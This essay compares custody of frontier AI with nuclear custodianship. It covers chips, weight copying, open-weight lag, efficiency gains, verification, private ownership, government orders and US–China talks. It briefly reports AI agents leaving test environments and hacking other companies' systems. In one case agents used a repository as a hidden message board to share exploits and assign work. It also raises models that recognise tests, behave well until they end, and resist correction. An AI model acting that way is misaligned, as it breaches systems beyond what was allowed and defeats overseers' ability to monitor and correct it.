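The five nuclear-weapon states have kept their position despite broken promises and expired treaties, partly because of the physical properties of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can detect. It stays where its owner puts it, a state either has one or does not, and the owner decides whether it explodes. Advanced AI has some of these properties only in part, and its owner may have no control over what it does.

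An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a huge set of numbers that a developer adjusts during training by running data through thousands of specialised chips. Developers call the calculation this takes "compute". A custodian of AI would therefore have to guard both the chips and the weights.

### Chips and enriched uranium

AI chips resemble nuclear material more closely than algorithms do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Their supply chain is complex and centralised, and because chips are physical objects, governments can track them and stop smuggling, which they can't do with algorithms. Chips also matter a great deal to how well a model performs. The paper cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its performance on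 standard tests.

But chips are harder to detect than uranium. Girish Sastry and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors. They add that chips do the processing, whereas uranium is the material being processed. A chip can help to train a dangerous model one month and sort holiday photographs the next, so an inspector who finds it sorting photographs learns little about its earlier use.

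Inspectors also cannot easily tell beneficial training from harmful training. Yonadav Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The same centrifuges can likewise make reactor fuel and bomb material, but enrichment changes the uranium itself, and inspectors can measure by how much.

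### Copies

The weights are much less like a weapon. They are a small file relative to the effort of producing them, and Alan Hickey warns in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) that someone could transfer or steal a model without being easily detected. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so nothing would be missing, as it would be if a warhead were stolen. Copying also makes disarmament harder to verify. South Africa could dismantle its bombs and show inspectors the material, but a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

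Some engineers are trying to tie models to particular machines. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), one method encrypts the weights so that they work only inside authorised hardware. A company called Taalas goes further and builds the weights permanently into the chip. Both methods could help a custodian keep its model to itself, but neither prevents a rival from training an equivalent one, and many developers want to give their models away.

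Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. Someone with moderate expertise can use the weights without paying the enormous cost of training, and the developer cannot recall them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long closed models keep their lead by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

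The size of the gap depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. Raschka also left out models that companies have built but not released, so the true frontier is probably further ahead.

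Even ten months is short by nuclear standards. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, and that added only one government to those with the weapon, whereas an open-weight release gives a model to everyone with the computers to run it. This pattern may not hold for superintelligence, since a developer whose AI sped up its research might pull far ahead, and companies that now publish weights might stop. But a state that claimed exclusive custody would have to explain how it would prevent open-weight releases abroad as well as at home.

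### A threshold that moves

The IAEA decides how often to inspect a nuclear site using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the figure allows for manufacturing losses and is not the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. Because the agency is short of money, the choice of number has become a political matter among its members.

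The nuclear threshold is therefore less exact than it looks, but it is stable. An inspector can use the same number for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink much from year to year.

The compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks as researchers find better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the rate by combining results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and relating it to training compute, F, with the equation C = k log F + b, where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k at 0.168 and finds that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. For capability to stay the same, log F must then fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute requirement falls to about a sixth of its previous level every year.

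Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training a model that governments consider too dangerous to spread. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold each year, after three years it will be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times lower. Other things equal, training such a model would then cost about $4.6 million. The table shows how much this cost depends on the annual rate of improvement.

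| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3× | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 6× | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| 50× | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |

The threefold rate comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The first and last rows are the ends of the range Ho and colleagues found when comparing three families of Meta's Llama models, so their central estimate is very uncertain. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but had too little data to check.

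If the cost of building a model with a given capability fell from $1 billion to $4.6 million in three years, a great many companies and governments could afford it instead of a few. To stay the only holder of that capability, the custodian would have to block ever smaller purchases of chips or keep the better algorithms secret. If the plutonium needed for a bomb shrank at the same rate, the IAEA's threshold would fall from 8 kilograms to 37 grams over the same period, and the agency would have to worry about laboratories as well as reactors.

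### What the example leaves out

In some respects, the calculation makes it look too easy for the technology to spread. It covers only one successful training run, not salaries, data, failed experiments or the cost of running the model afterwards. A newcomer with $4.6 million may not have the engineers to spend it well. The calculation also assumes that everyone learns the better algorithms, although leading companies keep many of theirs private.

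In other respects it makes AI look harder to spread than it is. Chips also get cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling roughly every two years, which would bring the $4.6 million down to about $1.6 million. And someone who steals or downloads the weights doesn't have to pay for training.

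The rate may also have changed since 2025. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text before their later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error in these predictions had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Greater spending on compute could explain some of the acceleration, so it can't be converted directly into a new figure for efficiency.

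The most important omission is that the leaders keep improving too. Pilz and colleagues point out that as algorithms improve, more people can reach a given level of performance, but those with the largest budgets can also reach a higher one. Big spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first. A leader might use its better model to protect everyone, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals with weaker models do. This would not work against every danger, because attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, perhaps including biotechnology.

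Unlike a nuclear custodian, whose capability lasts, an AI custodian would thus have only a head start, which it could extend only by continuing to build more powerful systems. Britain could stop enlarging its arsenal after the Cold War and remain a nuclear-weapon state, but an AI custodian that stopped building would soon have no capability that others lacked. Self-restraint helps a state win acceptance as a custodian, but with AI it would also make the state lose that position.

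### Who controls what the custodian holds?

A custodian with a short lead and insecure storage can still do the job for a while. Whether it can control what it holds is a more basic question. A government's promise to keep a warhead in its bunker has some credibility because a warhead does nothing by itself. Many warheads also have coded locks, so even the soldiers guarding them cannot set them off without authorization.

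A superintelligent system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and might be good at avoiding correction. If so, its owner's promises about how it will be used would mean very little. The other conditions for stewardship depend on the owner being able to control the system. A state cannot exercise restraint through a system that ignores its instructions, and other states gain little by holding that state to account after the system has escaped everyone's control.

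The companies building frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, do not claim to have solved this problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, refers to "our uncertainties about alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He concludes that companies must avoid letting AI build better AI without human oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its ability to oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. These statements deserve some weight because a company that sells AI has an incentive to sound confident.

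Kaplan was replying to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki suggested that each company set limits on the power of its models and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Under such a rule, a developer would have to show that it could control a more powerful model before building it. Truman, by contrast, claimed trusteeship of a weapon that already existed and could not act on its own.

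Nuclear control has never been perfect. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. But engineers could take the recovered parts to a laboratory, find out which switches had worked and improve the design. A misaligned AI system would be harder to examine if it could recognise a test and behave well until it ended.

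The argument for letting the most careful state build superintelligence, on the grounds that it is coming anyway, is persuasive only if care is enough to control it. Until some developer can show that it is, the argument supports a rule that stops everyone from building it.

### What the nuclear analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between AI and nuclear weapons recur across these works: AI is software, it develops very quickly, private industry leads the work, and inspectors would find it hard to monitor. AI is also useful across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. And no event has produced agreement about AI's risks as Hiroshima did about the bomb's.

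Hatz nonetheless defends the comparison because she finds that scholars use it in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They use the vocabulary of deterrence theory to describe rivalry between AI powers, and they learn from past failures what to avoid. The precedent of the Baruch Plan also makes equally bold ideas for AI easier to discuss.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does not help a state that wants to be a custodian. Such a state is arguing that an arrangement that worked for plutonium would work again, so it needs the close resemblance that Hatz says the other uses do not need.

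Some of the lessons count against the nuclear model. Toby Ord, in one of the works that Hatz covers, found that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He expects that key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate even under the same level of security, leaving rivals close behind. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues infer from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will consider an AI proposal unfair if it locks in one country's lead. They also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China do not yet have a similar shared understanding about AI.

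Hatz also warns that proposals relying on a "club" of technologically advanced states risk creating or deepening a global hierarchy, an old complaint about the nuclear order. The risk looks greater for AI. Under the NPT, states that gave up the bomb could still have reactors, because a power station and a warhead are different objects. An advanced AI model that can design a medicine may also be able to design a poison, so a club that withheld dangerous capabilities would often have to withhold beneficial ones too. The club could offer other states supervised use of its models, but they would then depend on it for a technology much more useful than nuclear weapons.

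### Counting chips

The best case for the analogy rests on verification, meaning the methods by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how governments might check that nobody was secretly conducting a large training run:

1. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Later chips could report their own location, which outsiders would check by timing the replies to servers around the world.
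2. They set aside sites that have too few chips to matter.
3. Each remaining site keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.
4. If too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a forbidden run, the site passes.

Inspectors could also limit the data flowing in and out of each group of chips. The chips could still run models for users, but training a large model across several groups would be inefficient. Whistleblowers and interviews would also help.

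States could begin the physical inspections at once. Most of the other methods need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart say that all of this would become harder with better algorithms and with training spread over many small sites. Their proposals also mainly measure the amount of training. They concede that the science of testing finished models is at an early stage, so even a perfect count of chips would not show that anyone controlled the resulting model.

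In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all the chip-hours it uses and what it uses them for. They admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum comment, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since smaller clusters are easier to hide. Another commenter fairly replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Monitoring can still delay the spread of dangerous models if they remain expensive to train, though falling training costs limit how long.

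The nuclear precedent also falls short on inspecting the leading powers, since the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT admit inspectors only to selected facilities, under what NEI Magazine calls "voluntary offer agreements". The data centres most in need of inspection belong to the leaders in AI, so a closer model would be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the missiles being destroyed.

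## Can states claim custody of AI that private companies hold?

Reagan and Gorbachev could open missile bases to each other's inspectors because their governments owned the bases. The leading American AI models belong to private companies, which build them, store the weights and sell access to hundreds of millions of people. A government that claims custody of these models may still have a case, since governments control many things they do not own. But it has to show that it can overrule the companies, and other states have to be able to see how.

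### The atomic monopoly

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took ownership of all such material in the country, including any made by private laboratories, and owned the plants that could produce it in quantity. The Commission could make bombs only as the president directed. The Act also restricted information about atomic weapons as soon as anyone thought of it, so a physicist who worked out a new design at home could not lawfully publish it.

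Private organisations still did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, General Electric took over the plant in 1946, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The government depended on their engineers. Contractors could leave, as DuPont did, but they could not sell plutonium or decide which countries should have it.

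In 1954 Congress let companies build reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. But according to notes to the U.S. Code, private ownership was not to diminish the Atomic Energy Commission's authority to regulate the material. Bombs remained state property, so American nuclear law offers two models, state ownership for weapons and licensing for power stations. A frontier AI model fits neither very well, because the same weights can be used to check a company's accounts and to attack its network.

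### Who decides who gets a model

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields have to apply through the company's verification programmes.

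This looks like a small version of the NPT's two classes of state, except that one company writes the criteria and judges the applicants. Anthropic possesses the technology, denies part of it to most people and sets the rules. A state might claim the same three rights as a steward.

The company can also change its mind quickly. It at first judged no existing safeguards good enough for a model of this class and let only a handful of organisations use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, so the decision may well have been right. But the same company had assessed the danger, designed the safeguards and stood to earn money from the release. OpenAI also restricted access in September, when it rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity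 and, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports, at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders check their judgement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently but within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

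Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is good for access, but a bank examiner's agency can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can publish a warning that somebody else has to act on.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later conceded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI researchers traced the breach back to early May. AI agents struggling with security tests had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They eventually used it as a message board to share partial exploits and assign work.

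Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had breached other companies' systems during tests. Meta's contractor blamed a misconfigured test environment. Companies deserve some credit for publishing these failures, since outsiders would otherwise have no safety record to examine. But that record is poor evidence that a custodian can keep its technology contained.

### The order of June 2026

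The US government showed in June that it could overrule a company within hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two newest models. The order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

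The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other companies' models could also find. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

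The department's legal authority was also doubtful. A foreigner who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The best argument for the order is that a rival could distill the model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the department's rules do not normally treat the possibility of such laborious copying as an export.

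The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

This is some evidence of what American custody might mean for other countries. The Commerce Department drew its line by citizenship, so it grouped a German hospital with a Chinese spy and put an American criminal on the other side. A steward acting for everyone's safety would have more reason to sort users by the risk they pose.

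### Rules in private

Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write standards. The administration has instead built up its oversight mostly in private, perhaps because Trump did not want to look like a regulator. In May he cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Fortune (2026). He signed a revised version in June without a ceremony.

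In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework under that order. It lets the government review a model for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models the framework covers. Nolan reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and that people familiar with it said it appeared to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

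The review may be less voluntary than it sounds. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

The public part of the policy is much softer. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

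Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Congress had a similar argument in 1946, when it chose a civilian commission over a plan that would have given the armed forces more control of atomic energy. It makes sense to keep a model's weaknesses secret, but secret rules are harder to defend, especially for a state that wants to be recognized as a steward. If even American voters cannot read the standards, other countries such as Brazil or Japan can hardly judge whether the United States is following them.

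### The cryptography findings

Companies also have to decide what to do when a model discovers something dangerous. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the American government. They had not broken the encryption, but VandeHei writes that the companies believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

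The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether both companies agreed to stop.

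Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic 2026). The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat and that newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". But they defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

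The same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies that they had committed in the September accord to act "in the best interest of the American people and the world". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes his statement and the companies' as coordinated.

It is hard to say who was in charge. The companies chose to look for weaknesses and report them, while the government influenced the timing of the disclosure and perhaps stopped some of the work. Neither side has cited a rule that would have settled a disagreement between them. Under the 1946 act, a scientist with a new idea for a bomb would not have had the companies' freedom to make such choices.

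The cooperation seems to have gone fairly well, since the public got a warning while there was still time to switch to safer encryption. But banks and governments worldwide use the same encryption, and they had to rely on two American companies and the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign messages. Although the NSA urged everyone to upgrade, against its interest as a codebreaker, foreign governments could not check what it had asked the companies to withhold.

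### Brussels and the antitrust courts

Foreign governments have a kind of power over privately owned AI that they never had over the bomb, because AI companies want to sell to those governments' citizens. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

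These powers may not cover the incidents that prompted the investigations. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can regulate a product in Europe but not the experiment in California that went wrong before the product was sold.

In the United States, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Calling for a slowdown is different from agreeing to one, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

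The suit nonetheless points to a real problem with private custodians. Governments can agree to limit their missiles by treaty, but if companies agree to limit their products, a court may find that they have formed a cartel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their opposition was reasonable, since an exemption for safety could also protect companies that wanted to keep prices high and newcomers out.

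### China's laboratories

The best-known Chinese AI developers are private companies too, but the party-state has more ways to direct them. The Communist Party has cells inside large firms. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and since 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. State funds have also acquired a 1 per cent stake and a board seat at subsidiaries of some internet companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

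China's government could probably use these powers to take custody of a model faster than the American government could, and with less litigation. It has not used them to keep the best Chinese models in the country. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, although the model was only a few months behind the leading closed ones.

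Moonshot did restrain itself somewhat. According to The Next Web, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the released model was still much better at hacking. Moonshot alone seems to have decided how much to remove. A state with almost complete power over a laboratory can therefore still lose custody of a model if it lets the laboratory publish the weights.

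### Companies that governed

English School writers usually assume that states are the custodians of international order. Bull considered a future in which states shared authority with other bodies, as medieval rulers had with the Church, but did not think it had arrived. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues 2026) suggests that AI might bring it closer by giving corporations and wealthy individuals a larger part in global governance. The paper calls this a "systems transition" but leaves open whether it will happen, because Washington and Beijing still act on the logic of great power politics.

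Companies have had such a role before. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman study what they call company-states, which combined a corporation's shareholders and pursuit of profit with some of the powers of a sovereign. The English East India Company is the most famous. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600, and it later made war and treaties, minted coins and ran courts. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, so an Asian ruler, as well as its own, recognized its authority.

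If special rights depend on recognition by others, they need not belong only to governments, so English School theory can accommodate a custodian that is not a state. But the East India Company had a public charter that set out its powers and that Parliament could amend or refuse to renew, whereas AI companies have ordinary certificates of incorporation. No government has formally delegated a custodian's role to them, and the September accord is too short and too voluntary to do so.

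The company's later history shows how slowly a state may take control. The company kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769–70, which killed a very large number of people. By 1772 it needed a government loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to regulate it. Edmund Burke argued in 1783 that the company's powers were a trust, and that it was "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable". A board of ministers began supervising the company the next year, but the British government did not take over the company's Indian territories until 1858, after a huge rebellion.

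Burke, who demanded accountability, described trusteeship better than Truman did, but in practice the East India Company became accountable to London. Indians had no more say after the Crown took over in 1858 than they had had under the company. The same could happen with AI, because moving a model from a company to its government would let the government overrule the engineers but give other countries no say.

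### Should the state own frontier AI?

Supporters of state ownership can point out that a state can promise other states only what it controls. An American president who agreed with China to halt a dangerous line of research would need the power to stop companies in San Francisco from pursuing it. State ownership would also remove the commercial pressure to release a model early, which is considerable when companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Government laboratories could cooperate on safety without fear of an antitrust suit, and they might guard their model weights better than the companies, which, as VandeHei notes, currently handle their own security.

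The precedent of 1946 is weaker for AI, however, because Washington had already paid for almost the whole atomic industry, at about $2 billion. Congress was mostly deciding which part of the government should have it. The American constitution requires the state to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in a funding round in May 2026. A president could not simply seize the laboratories in an emergency, either. Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

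The government would also need the company's staff. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign staff from a model's weights could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix its problems, and a nationalised laboratory with strict security rules might lose many of them for good. The laboratory would also have to keep serving ordinary customers, whereas plutonium had no everyday uses in 1946.

The most serious objection to state custody is that it would remove a check on government power. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". People can disagree about whether a company should be able to refuse its government in this way, but no company could have refused if the government had owned the laboratory. Foreigners would lose a check too, because the European Commission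 can fine OpenAI but could hardly fine the United States.

Licensing would achieve much of what supporters of ownership want at a lower cost. Congress could require developers to prove that they can contain a model before training or releasing it, and let a civilian agency stop those that fail. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill in July for a government "kill switch". The Defense Production Act of 1950 already partly solves the antitrust problem by giving companies a defence when they join government-sponsored voluntary agreements.

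For today's models, that seems clearly better than state ownership. The case for state ownership strengthens as AI approaches superintelligence, because few people would want a private board to hold that much power, however good its auditors. But changing the owner would not solve the problem of control, since the government would be employing the same engineers.

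## What have the United States and China claimed and agreed about advanced AI?

Only a government can make promises about AI laboratories to another government, no matter who owns them. The United States and China have talked officially about AI since 2024, and the promises they have exchanged are few and brief. These promises concern how the two countries treat each other and handle their own weapons, but so far not what other countries may build.

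### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, particularly on chips.

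China's team at the talks came mainly from the Foreign Ministry department that deals with North America, with support from the technical ministries. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Staffing is weak evidence of motive, but the inference is consistent with what both governments did later.

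*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from an American national laboratory, calls the results of the talks modest. The two sides later agreed to arrange a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but Biden left office before they held one.

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's own summary of the meeting included the point. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise in 2022, so the change was mainly that China joined them. Nobody can verify compliance, because inspectors would need to examine the command systems that each state guards most closely. Still, this is the clearest recorded case of both governments accepting a limit on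 themselves, and they did so without demanding anything of other states.

### Beijing, May 2026

The second Trump administration was at first lukewarm about reviving the talks and bargained with China mainly over chips. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results, including 200 Boeing aircraft and the reopening of the Chinese market to more than 400 American beef plants, but does not mention AI.

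Two days after the White House published its list, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. He said that the two countries, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together so that AI would contribute to the "common welfare of the international community" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), sees the same split in how the two governments presented the whole summit, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine.

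American officials did discuss AI in interviews. Trump told Fox News that other nations were in the AI race "but mostly it is the two of us". Asked about guardrails, he said he wanted some but that it was hard to agree on them while competing. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also thought it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and believed China wanted to talk because of that lead.

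### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of any AI incident serious enough to count as a national security event. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", through a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips, which China had most wanted to reopen.

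By the end of Xi's visit, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but they used different names for them. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" in its list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

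The White House also said that both presidents had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement, and Chinese officials went on using the old term. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, but the term already meant machines that exceed human ability. A reader of the American text could easily think that the two governments had taken joint charge of such machines, when their dialogue could deal with ordinary software instead.

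Neither government has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear what would justify using it or how much each side would have to disclose. The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war.

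A similar rule for AI would be harder to write, because problems can develop for weeks before anyone notices, as they did before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would also depend on private companies, because the American government can warn China of an incident only after a company has discovered and reported it.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Greer, a member of the American delegation, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthrough, but says analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

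### Shenzhen, November 2026

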